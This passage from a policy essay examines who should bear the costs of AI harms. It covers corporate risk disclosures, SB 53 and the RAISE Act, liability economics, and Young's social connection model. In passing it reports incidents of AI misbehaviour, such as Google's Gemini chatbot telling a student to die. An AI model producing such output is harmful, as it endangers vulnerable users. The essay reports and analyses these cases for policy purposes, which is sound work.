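The researchers used two of Anthropic's Claude models to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into the 24 risk types of the AI Risk Repository. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). For each incident, the researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing.

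In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings and did so again afterwards. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk both before and after the incident for 845 incidents (44.5%), only afterwards for 99 (5.2%) and only beforehand for seven. They never disclosed it for the other 950, half the total.

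Allmendinger and colleagues use two ideas of harm to society, and the results depend on which one is meant. *Social system harms* cover three risk types: damage to the shared information environment, disinformation and mass surveillance, and the concentration of power. They also recorded where each harm first arose, and called it *systemic* if it arose in a wider system such as the labour market or public institutions. Their coding rules class any harm that "exists only in aggregate" as systemic, which is close to the idea of a diffuse harm.

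| Incidents | Risk type never disclosed |
|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 50% (950 of 1,901) |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% (263 of 796) |
| Systemic harms | 60% (190 of 315) |
| Social system harms | 98% (165 of 169) |

The 98% figure does not apply to all diffuse harms. Of the 315 systemic incidents, 103 were also social system harms, and companies had disclosed almost none of those. Among the remaining 212, the share never disclosed works out to about 42%, which is lower than the average for all incidents. So the main disclosure gap is in a few types of harm, and companies do warn investors about some harms that arise in wider systems.

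Disclosure of the risks of lost jobs and dependence on chatbots falls in between. The study counts lost jobs under employment and dependence on chatbots under overreliance and unsafe use. For each type, companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 55% to 64% of incidents. Across these two types, privacy, discrimination and toxic content, the share of incidents in which the risk was never disclosed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

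Allmendinger and colleagues think the pattern depends on who can make a company pay. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, which gives investors a reason to care. When a company damages the information environment, the harm falls on the public at large, and individuals rarely have a claim. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive.

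Companies that disclose many risks will match some incidents by luck, so the researchers tested for this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have previously disclosed the relevant risk for 29% of social system harms, but they had actually disclosed it for 1%. The gap between system failures and social system harms also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet had previously disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

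The result depends more on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%. Under the broader categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counted as a warning about damage to the information environment. The researchers reasonably consider that too generous, but the 98% figure partly reflects a strict standard.

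The sample also has important gaps. Incident databases rely on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies and dramatic events, so a slow rise in loneliness may never appear in them. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample excludes 6,771 of the original 9,001 incidents because they involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. A missing disclosure is also not necessarily illegal, since a harm can be serious for the public but too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

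### Looking for a danger and paying for the damage

A duty to identify and reduce a risk (a role-responsibility) is different from a duty to bear the cost if the harm happens (a liability). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) quotes Hochul describing the RAISE Act as holding developers accountable for "their safety and transparency protocols". Her description is accurate, but that accountability is much narrower than accountability for what their models do.

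SB 53 bases penalties on a developer's conduct, regardless of how much damage its model does. Suppose a developer properly assesses the risk of cyberattacks, follows its published framework, and reports promptly when its model still shuts down a hospital network. It owes no penalty under the law, however large the hospital's losses. A developer that never publishes a framework can owe $1 million even if its model has done no harm.

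The hospital may still recover its losses another way. Both state laws leave existing legal remedies in place, and the EU has separate rules on liability for defective products. So a listed risk can lead to accountability both before and after the harm.

Many cumulative costs create neither a duty to identify them nor liability for them. The Manila clerk's lost job is outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the model's developer has no duty under SB 53 to look for it, and probably no liability for it either. The same is true when a person becomes slightly lonelier because friends now consult chatbots. These costs stay with the people who suffer them, although leaving them off the list is not a decision that they are unimportant or that somebody else should bear them.

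### Should the lists be longer?

There are good reasons for keeping the lists short. A company can test before release whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and it can decide in advance which results would stop the release. It can't easily test whether a model will weaken public trust over the next ten years. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers works well for the first kind of risk and badly for the second.

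Severity also matters, because no payment can bring back the victims of a biological attack, while someone who loses a job can at least receive money or training later. It therefore makes sense to use scarce expertise to prevent such an attack. A company with fifty risks to assess might also write a few paragraphs on each without studying any of them seriously.

Hochul's complaint about specificity raises a problem of fairness, because the state can't reasonably punish a company for breaking a law unless the company can tell what the law requires. A rule to "assess all harm to society" would give developers little guidance and regulators wide discretion. These laws also don't have to cover everything. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals address other issues, such as bias and discrimination.

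One argument against short lists of risks is that they can miss small losses that add up across many people. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them lost just two dollars, the total would be $1.4 billion, well above the property threshold in SB 53. A threshold for single incidents is therefore a poor way to find the largest total costs. This example doesn't show that AI is harmful overall, since the same people might gain far more than two dollars from using it.

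The argument from measurability is also weaker than it seems. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a much larger version of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues on AI assistants and loneliness. The study could measure the effect of the company's own product, even though it could not show which company caused a national rise in loneliness.

Supporters of California's law can reply that the list is only a beginning. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for future regulation. But companies will mostly report on catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, so most of the evidence will be about harms already on the list. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of three definitions that concern which models and developers the law covers, but not of its definition of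 catastrophic risk.

Adding items to the lists might not achieve much, though. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, when an incident occurred of a type that companies had already disclosed as a risk, they left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific revisions in another 44%. A company required to mention "risks to society" could write one vague sentence and repeat it every year. A duty to run a particular study and publish the results would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate, and it would answer much of the objection about specificity. It would still not require the company to pay for any harm the study found.

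## Why should providers answer for costs that others helped to cause?

There are five main reasons AI providers might have to answer for costs that deployers, users and competitors also helped to cause. Providers might be more careful if they had to pay. They can often prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone else, and they know things about their systems that others don't. They also profit from those systems, and they take part in an economy that may treat some people unjustly. Some of these reasons justify making a company pay for past harm, while others justify only a duty to prevent harm or help repair it.

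### Paying would make providers more careful

The incentive argument assumes that companies buy a precaution only when they expect it to save them more money than it costs. Suppose an AI company could spend $10 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss to society falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the precaution saves five times what it costs.

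Now suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the loss. The precaution would cut its own expected loss from $10 million a year to $5 million, and the company would not spend $10 million to save $5 million. It would buy the precaution only if it had to bear more than a fifth of the loss.

This reasoning still applies when other companies contributed to the danger. Suppose ten companies contributed equally and a court would make each pay a tenth of the damage. The victims would recover everything and the division would look fair, but a company that could halve the danger by itself would still not do so. To give it the right incentive, the law would have to raise its bill by the full amount of the harm it could have prevented.

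Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build the same idea into a mathematical model of companies that deploy AI agents. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Each company chooses how much effort to put into checking its agents' work, and it stops when

marginal cost of checking = θ × (1 − τ) × L × s′

Here θ is the share of the social cost that the company bears, τ measures how well the agents' goals match what people want on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the amount of work the agents do. The last term, s′, is how much a little more checking raises the share of that work people can verify. A planner acting for society would set θ to 1. Each extra unit of checking costs more than the one before, so a company with a lower θ checks less, and as θ approaches zero it stops checking.

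Unlike the all-or-nothing precaution in the first example, checking falls gradually as the company's share of the social cost falls. If the marginal cost of checking rises in proportion to the amount done, and every unit of checking does equal good, a company that bears a tenth of the social cost does a tenth of the checking that society would want.

Catalini and colleagues expect θ to be lowest when harms are diffuse or delayed, or when enforcement is weak. Companies would then take the least care over the harms that are hardest to charge them for. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate θ for any real company, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also concerns deployers, and a developer that sells them an AI model would need its own reason to be careful.

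Having to pay also affects how much of an activity a company does. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a classic paper in the economics of law, considers someone who takes proper care but does not pay for the accidents that still happen. That person expands the activity until doing more brings them no further benefit. Society would be better off if they stopped earlier, when the benefit of doing a little more equals the accident losses it adds. A chatbot company could therefore take every reasonable precaution and still encourage people to use its product too much.

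Companies already bear some losses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm whose more capable AI systems need wider access to its data, so a break-in does more damage. The firm deploys less AI because of this risk, even without a law requiring it to. But it ignores losses to outsiders, which widen the range of cases in which society would want it to deploy even less. The incentive argument is about these losses to outsiders.

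Charging providers also works well only if the charge matches the loss to society, which is difficult to calculate for jobs. Suppose a clerk in Manila earns $10,000 a year and could earn $7,000 elsewhere. A bank replaces the clerk with software that costs $2,000 a year to build and run. The bank gains $8,000 and the clerk loses $3,000, so together they are $5,000 better off. If the software costs $9,000 instead, the bank gains $1,000 and the clerk still loses $3,000, so together they are $2,000 worse off.

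A charge of $3,000 would allow the first replacement and prevent the second. A charge equal to the clerk's whole wage would prevent both, including the one that leaves society richer. Whoever sets the charge therefore needs to know what the clerk's next job will pay.

A new charge for past harm cannot change how careful a company was. The incentive argument therefore supports making companies pay for harm only under a rule they knew about, or could have expected, when they acted. It also gives no reason to send the money to the victims, since a fine or tax of the same size would have the same effect on the company.

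### Providers can often prevent harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* illustrates this with a factory that pollutes the air around a household. If moving the household would cost less than cleaning up the factory, the household may be the cheapest cost avoider, even though it was bothering no one. In other cases the factory is in the best position to prevent the pollution, because it knows its own machinery best and has the most control over it.

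Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a legal test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They compared it with the Learned Hand test for negligence, named after a US judge. Under Hand's test, a party was negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. The company that refused to spend $10 million to prevent an expected $50 million in losses would be negligent, but a court would need to know both figures to reach that conclusion.

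Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred to ask who was in the best position to compare those costs and act on the result. Under their test, that party pays for the harm whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, so it has a reason to work out the figures itself and the court doesn't have to.

For AI, the argument depends on one developer supplying many deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of preventing an agent from producing prohibited content or reproducing sensitive training data. A safeguard in the model does this more reliably than separate, overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. Suppose the developer could add one for $1 million, while 500 software firms would each have to spend $20,000 on their own versions. The firms would spend $10 million in total, and some of their versions would probably fail. The developer would be the cheapest cost avoider,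 even though the harm would happen in another firm's product.

Under the same test, parties other than the provider should answer for some harms. A companion app's provider can change how the app responds to a lonely user, probably more cheaply than millions of users can change their habits. But a model developer can't easily stop a bank from cutting its support staff unless it refuses to let anyone use the model for customer service. The bank and the call-centre operator can delay the cuts, retrain staff or move them to other work, so they can probably avoid the clerk's loss at lower cost than the developer can.

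When several parties can each reduce the danger, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party with nothing to lose under the liability rule will invest too little in prevention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) nevertheless favours making developers alone liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, without proof of carelessness and up to a limit. The advantage is that everyone knows in advance who will pay. This approach seems more suitable for catastrophes, where safeguards in the model matter most, than for a bank's customer-service agent, which the bank would have less reason to supervise if it had no liability.

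*The Economics of Strict Liability* describes an objection from the economist Mario Rizzo, who doubts that courts can identify which party could prevent a harm at lower cost while technology is changing. A safeguard that only a developer can build this year may be something any deployer can buy next year. Rizzo would instead hold whoever caused the harm liable, even if they behaved reasonably. That rule is simpler to apply when one factory pollutes one household. The clerk's loss has several causes, so a court cannot decide who should pay based on causation alone.

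If a company could have prevented a harm at the time, that control is a reason for it to pay for the harm. This applies even if the company wasn't to blame, so the result can conflict with ordinary ideas of fault. If the company became able to help only afterwards, its control supports a duty to repair the harm or prevent more of it, but not a duty to pay for what had already happened.

### Providers know things that others cannot

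People cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. If one party knows of a danger or could easily discover it, and the others couldn't, there is a good case that that party should warn them, remove the danger or answer for the result.

A provider's knowledge can matter because it may be able to detect effects that individual users cannot. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that AI assistants had a small effect on loneliness. A single user could not have discovered this, because loneliness varies for many other reasons, but a provider could look for the effect among its own users.

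The provider's obligations would depend on when it learned of the effect. Until then, the argument supports a duty to investigate. Once the provider has found a harmful effect, it has a duty to tell users and try to reduce the harm. If it conceals the finding and changes nothing, there is a case for making it pay for the harm that follows.

But knowledge is often scattered along the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best what they will use a system for, but may not know about weaknesses that someone found further up the chain. A developer might know that its model gives confident answers to questions it has misunderstood, while only the bank using it knows that many customers ask about emergency loans. Each has information the other needs, so the argument implies that both have a duty to share it, but doesn't justify charging every cost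 to the developer.

The law already limits liability to harms that people could foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a developer and a deployer often build a single-purpose system together, and both can usually foresee the harms it might cause. More parties handle general-purpose AI, and it is often unclear where one company's role ends and the next one's begins. Its developer can more plausibly claim not to have foreseen a particular use.

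To avoid rewarding deliberate ignorance, a rule could charge companies for costs they *should* have known about, given how cheaply they could have discovered them. Zhao and colleagues needed only 625 participants, so a very large chatbot company would have little excuse for never having studied loneliness, though failing to predict how chatbots would change friendships over the next twenty years would be more excusable.

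### Those who profit should share the cost

The benefit argument is that, in fairness, a party that takes the gains from an activity should not leave the losses to other people. A bank will pay more for an AI customer-service agent if it expects to save more on wages, so part of the seller's revenue comes from the same change that puts a clerk out of work. The seller should therefore return some of its gain to people like the clerk. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which companies keep the gains from unchecked agents while the public bears the risk.

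This argument can support payment for past harm even if the company was careful, could not have foreseen the harm and had no cheap way to prevent it. But it can't justify a payment larger than the company's gain. If a company made $50 million from a product that did $5 billion of damage, benefit alone supports a claim for at most $50 million, and any further payment needs a different justification.

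The bank's shareholders also benefit through higher profits, its customers may pay lower fees, and together they may gain far more than the company that sold the software. If benefiting were enough to create a duty to pay, a customer who saved two dollars a year would owe the clerk something.

A company can also benefit from a harm it had no part in. A firm that sells retraining courses earns more when call centres close, but few people would say it should pay for the harm the closures cause. And an AI company that loses money on every sale has no profit to share, though its product may do as much harm as a profitable competitor's. Benefit is therefore a more convincing basis for deciding how much each contributor should pay than for deciding who contributed.

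### Taking part in an unjust system

An outcome can seem unjust even though no single participant behaved badly. The political philosopher Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, examined this problem in the clothing industry. The US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Many of the small firms were barely solvent. Workers often received less than 6% of the retail price, and the retailer could truthfully say that it did not run the factories.

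Young distinguishes two ways of assigning responsibility in such cases. Under the more familiar *liability model*, responsibility falls on whoever is to blame for a particular wrong. Young's alternative, the *social connection model*, applies to *structural injustice*. Here, the combined actions of many people and institutions put large groups at systematic risk of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power over them or great wealth. Most of those involved may be pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules. Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the injustice shares a responsibility to help remedy it, even if they neither intended nor directed the result.

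They do not all have to do the same things. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), lists the four parameters that Young used to guide each participant. They would apply to AI and call-centre work roughly as follows:

- *Power* is the ability to influence the process. A large model developer can set conditions for the firms that build on its model, while a small software firm has little influence over a bank.
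- *Privilege* is the advantage a participant gets from the process. A profitable provider can usually afford to change its behaviour more easily than a struggling call-centre operator can.
- *Interest* is a participant's stake in changing the process. The clerks have the greatest interest, so they share the responsibility even though they are the ones who suffer.
- *Collective ability* is the capacity to act through an existing group. A union or an industry association can negotiate about retraining in a way that scattered individuals can't.

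As Gunnemyr explains, this responsibility involves no blame and leaves people some choice about how to carry it out. Parents should make sure their children learn to swim, for instance, but can decide when and how. The responsibility is a duty to change the process that produces injustice, not to compensate its victims. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) calls it political responsibility, as opposed to moral or legal responsibility. A provider might satisfy it by supporting better severance laws or helping its customers retrain their staff. A court could not use it to order the provider to pay a clerk's lost wages.

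Gunnemyr argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a duty. A bystander may have to rescue a drowning child even if they had no part in the accident. Similarly, an outsider who can end an injustice may have a duty to do so. A participant may have no such duty if they have a good excuse or a more important obligation. Gunnemyr suspects that participation seems to matter because most participants also meet some other condition, such as benefiting from the injustice, helping to cause it or being able to change it.

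That criticism is quite strong in the case of AI companies. Without its influence over other firms, its profits and its knowledge, a provider would be one small participant among thousands, and there would be little reason to ask more of it than of anyone else. A government that never sold any software may be able to do much more for the clerks than the provider can.

Sharing responsibility widely could also make it easier to overlook wrongdoing. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's social connection model plays down the American people's culpability for voting to continue the Iraq war. A provider that had hidden evidence of harm might similarly describe itself as one participant among many. But the model need not replace the liability model, and a company could be to blame for concealing a danger while sharing the wider duty with everyone else.

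Young's model also covers only injustice, so it leaves out some societal-scale harms. Call-centre workers who repeatedly lose work and can't realistically retrain might count as suffering injustice under her definition. Millions of people who feel slightly lonelier after using a chatbot probably wouldn't, even though their combined loss may be large.

### Whom experts expect to act

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports ratings by 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then change their answers. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

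For each risk, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Members of the public whom AI affects indirectly had a median of only 2 or 3 for most risks, yet the experts considered both them and users highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

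Many of the experts' written reasons resemble the control argument. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms and called the platforms "the best point of intervention". Others used similar reasoning to reach different answers. An expert on privacy put deployers first because they choose which data to collect, how long to keep it and which model to buy. Another, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that if the law held knife makers more responsible than knife users, the makers would eventually sell only blunt knives.

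The ratings show whom the experts expect to act, but they don't establish who should pay, because each rating combined an actor's obligation, capability and causal influence in a single number. Two experts could give a developer a 4, one because the developer had caused much of the harm and the other because it had the best engineers. The first reason might support charging the developer for past damage, while the second supports only a duty to help.

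The paper acknowledges that its data cannot show how best to hold each actor accountable. It attributes most of the disagreement about responsibility to differences over values, which more data would not resolve. The panel may not represent AI experts generally, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The paper reports that the bank did not influence the results, but as a user of AI, the bank has a stake in how much responsibility falls on deployers.

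MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that incentives are misaligned because those most vulnerable are not those most responsible. That is plausible, although the study's expert ratings do not measure how companies behave. The experts also rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, partly because they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. These pressures may still be too weak, because a developer that slows down to make its product safer may lose customers to competitors, while everyone shares the benefit of the added safety. A company that sincerely accepts a duty to prevent harm may therefore need a rule that binds its competitors to act on that duty without losing business to them.

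## When should users, deployers or governments bear the costs instead?

A rule that binds every provider could still make the wrong party pay. Some economists, lawyers and technologists argue that the people who use AI, the organisations that deploy it, or taxpayers should bear many of these costs. Most accept that providers help to cause the harm but doubt that making providers pay is efficient, fair or democratic.

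### General-purpose models and the choices of others

The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of what people will do with it. A bank may connect the model to account records, write the model's instructions for handling lost cards and decide when a human takes over. A school may use the same model to mark essays. Each knows its own customers or pupils much better than the developer does. This is one argument for making the school, rather than the developer, bear the cost of unfair marks.

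What counts as fair depends on the setting, and researchers know little about how a provider's choices affect fairness once an organisation puts the model to use. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore would have providers study how their choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply, rather than guarantee fair outcomes. Deployers would test the system where they use it and disclose information about its users.

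Epic, a US health-records company, built software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the software did well in internal validation and far worse in hospitals. The case supports the claim that deployers are often the first who can see a failure, but it does not show that they should pay for it, because a hospital that relied on the validation had good reason to expect better.

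In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a company should be excused for a product's harmful uses because the product also has other uses. They conclude that this excuse is persuasive only in some circumstances. One relevant difference is how much control the company has over the product's use. A company that sells rope has no further contact with it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account.

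A model's generality can even be a reason to charge its maker. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, made this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. Bourgon said that the same system could help with drug discovery and with hacking, so it would be difficult to handle liability one sector at a time (testimony on openparliament.ca). The argument is stronger for dangerous abilities that a model has wherever anyone uses it than for call-centre jobs, where the bank's own decisions matter more.

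Some providers try to pass the cost to users by telling them to check the output. A German court rejected this defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Schneier compares the case with an older distinction between phone companies, which are not liable for the words they carry for other people, and newspapers, which are liable for what they choose to publish. Google looked more like a newspaper because it presented the answers itself. A developer that supplies a model to a bank fits neither description well, since it doesn't simply carry the bank's words or decide what the bank publishes.

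### Innovators leave most of the gain to others

Charging companies for the harm they cause can discourage useful work if they don't also get credit for the benefits. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations.

When an innovation makes a product cheaper to produce, a company can keep the saving as profit or pass it to customers through lower prices. Nordhaus used data on profits and productivity in US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that companies at first kept about 7% of the gain, as profit above the normal return on their capital. Nordhaus judged that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. After ten years it would be below 1%, while customers would still be getting the cheaper product.

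Suppose an AI service creates $1 billion in benefits for society and $50 million in harm, and its provider keeps 2% of the benefits, or $20 million. If the provider had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $30 million. Unless it could raise its prices, it would withdraw the service, even though the service makes society $950 million better off.

But if competitors face the same charge, they can all raise their prices. Customers would then pay $50 million more for something worth far more than that to them, and most would still buy it. The objection is therefore weak where the benefits go to paying customers, but stronger where they go to people who pay nothing, such as students with free accounts or firms that copy a new method. Governments can reward those benefits separately, for example through research grants, and still charge for the harm.

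The 2% figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and AI companies may keep much more or much less. Productivity statistics also don't subtract harms such as pollution, so a company's share of the net benefit could be larger.

Economic models have mixed implications for how much providers should pay. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) summarises work by the economist Joshua Gans on a provider that sells the same service to productive users, attackers and defenders. A higher price makes attackers and defenders put in less effort. Where the target has a defence, attacks succeed just as often, so society saves the resources that both sides would have spent. But the higher price also excludes some productive users, and compensating victims weakens defence. If access for cybersecurity is fixed and the provider is a monopoly, partial liability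 can be justified, but full liability never is when the service is worth providing.

Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, are less sympathetic to providers. They find that setting AI liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can benefit society, even when it reduces research, because it discourages companies from giving their systems too much autonomy. For extreme risks, they find that regulation can work better than liability. Neither model covers lost jobs or loneliness. In both, lost innovation is one harm to weigh against others, which is quite different from exempting providers altogether.

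In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules for general-purpose models, partly because negligence is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. A provider would have to pay for an accident only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

Even this rule could have a bad side effect. The ALI Adviser explains that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. That would weaken the argument that providers should be responsible because of what they know, unless the law also required them to run particular studies and publish the results.

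### Dean Ball's case against AI liability

Dean Ball, a US policy analyst, is a leading critic of leaving AI to tort law, which lets injured people sue even if they have no contract with whoever harmed them. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* begins its history with contracts, in which buyers and sellers agreed in advance who would pay if something went wrong. In the mid-20th century, a group of judges and scholars including Calabresi promoted strict liability for products, under which a manufacturer pays even without proof that it was careless. They hoped companies would compete to make safer goods.

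Ball calls the result a failure. People sue the richest company with a plausible connection to the harm. Someone hit by a car, for example, may sue the carmaker because it has plenty of money and the driver may have none. Juries decide scientific questions on which experts disagree. Medical malpractice insurance premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and many vaccine companies closed or left the US market. Some towns could not get insurance, so they cancelled recreation programmes and removed diving boards from swimming pools. Victims often do badly too. Ball borrows the writer Peter Huber's comparison of the system to a casino, because a few people win a fortune while most of those with legitimate claims get nothing.

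These costs are serious, but "failure" is too strong a verdict. Ball concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, and without an estimate we can't tell whether its benefits outweighed its costs. Ball also added a correction to the essay, noting that influential guidance for judges in 1998 moved US law on design defects towards weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Part of the system Ball attacks had already changed.

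Ball doesn't think users should bear every loss. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the second essay in the series, he considers who should pay when an AI system makes a mistake its user could not have foreseen and a stranger loses money. He would like to revive contracts, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A provider might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital, and the contract could include compensation for outsiders. In return, the provider would be protected from tort claims. Ball does not expect such contracts to be enough for catastrophic risks.

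A later proposal, Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies more on oversight. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models.

A reader's comment below the second essay identifies the main problem with relying on contracts, which is that they can settle how a provider and its customer share a loss, but an injured bystander has signed nothing. If a careless provider doesn't pay, the bystander bears the loss, although the provider could have prevented the injury much more easily. Leaving the loss with the bystander is also a policy choice. Ball's contracts could cover bystanders, but the provider and its customer would have little reason to be generous unless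 the law would otherwise make them pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil takes the opposite view to Ball and would apply strict liability to the most advanced AI, as the law already does to blasting with dynamite.

### Losses that come through prices and wages

None of these rules would help the Manila clerk much, because the clerk has lost a job but has not suffered an injury that tort law usually recognises. Standard welfare economics gives a reason not to charge anyone for that loss.

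Economists distinguish two ways a transaction can hurt outsiders. Factory smoke is a *technological externality*, because the neighbours lose clean air and nobody gains it. A *pecuniary externality* affects outsiders only through prices. Suppose a new bakery forces an older one to cut the price of a loaf from $3 to $2. On each loaf it still sells, the older bakery loses a dollar and a customer gains a dollar, so the two changes cancel out in society's total. Making the new bakery pay for the older one's loss would discourage the competition that made bread cheaper.

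The same reasoning applies to wages. If chatbots reduce the hourly wage of call-centre clerks from $5 to $4, the clerks lose a dollar for each hour they work and their employer saves a dollar. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a clerk who lost a job could find another that paid about as much. Society would gain because the employer gets the same work done more cheaply.

Real labour markets differ from this picture because wages aren't always fully flexible. The clerk in the earlier example earns $10,000 a year, could earn $7,000 elsewhere, and loses the job to software that costs $9,000. If wages were fully flexible, the clerk could offer to stay for $8,500, and both the clerk and the bank would be better off than if the software replaced the clerk. A minimum wage, a contract or custom may prevent this, in which case the replacement leaves society worse off.

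Another problem is that clerks generally can't buy insurance against a long decline in call-centre work. In 1986, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that losses through prices do affect total welfare when information is imperfect or some markets are missing. Someone who loses most of their income at once may have to sell their home or stop paying for medicine, which can harm them more than the same amount of money benefits the bank's shareholders. The government also loses tax revenue and may have to pay the clerk benefits, which the bank has no reason to consider when it buys the software.

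Adding up gains and losses in dollars also ignores distribution, because it treats a dollar the same whoever has it. An innovation can pass this test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them anything. Someone who cares about the clerk can accept the whole economic argument and still want the clerk to be compensated.

AI developers are not the only cause of job losses. A clerk who loses a job to a chatbot needs the same help as one who loses it to a foreign competitor or a recession. Public unemployment insurance and retraining can serve all three without anyone having to prove what caused each layoff. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026)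 also addresses its proposals to policymakers, grouping them into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

The argument from prices applies only to losses caused through prices, so providers can't use it to excuse harms such as a hacked hospital, a polluted information environment or a lonelier teenager.

### Decisions that belong to elected governments

An AI company that had to answer for unemployment would have a reason to try to control it. It might forbid its model to do certain jobs, or refuse to supply banks that planned to cut staff. If it had to answer for lost trust, it would have a reason to decide which opinions its chatbot should encourage. Nobody elected AI companies to make such choices, or to decide how many people should work in call centres or how teenagers should spend their evenings. Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1970 that business managers who spend shareholders'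 money on social aims are in effect collecting taxes and deciding how to spend them, which is a government's job.

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) warns that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. Giving AI companies a broad duty to look after society could concentrate them further. Ball similarly objects that judges and scholars built most of the modern US liability system without a vote in any legislature. But legislatures can override such rules, as Congress did when it limited liability for Covid vaccines.

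The objection is convincing against an open-ended duty to prevent social harm, but much less so against a charge set by a legislature. Elected politicians then put a price on the harm, and the company decides only how to respond. A duty to publish research on loneliness also leaves the public to decide what to do. Companies already influence work and culture through the products they choose to build, and they would keep that influence if they were relieved of responsibility.

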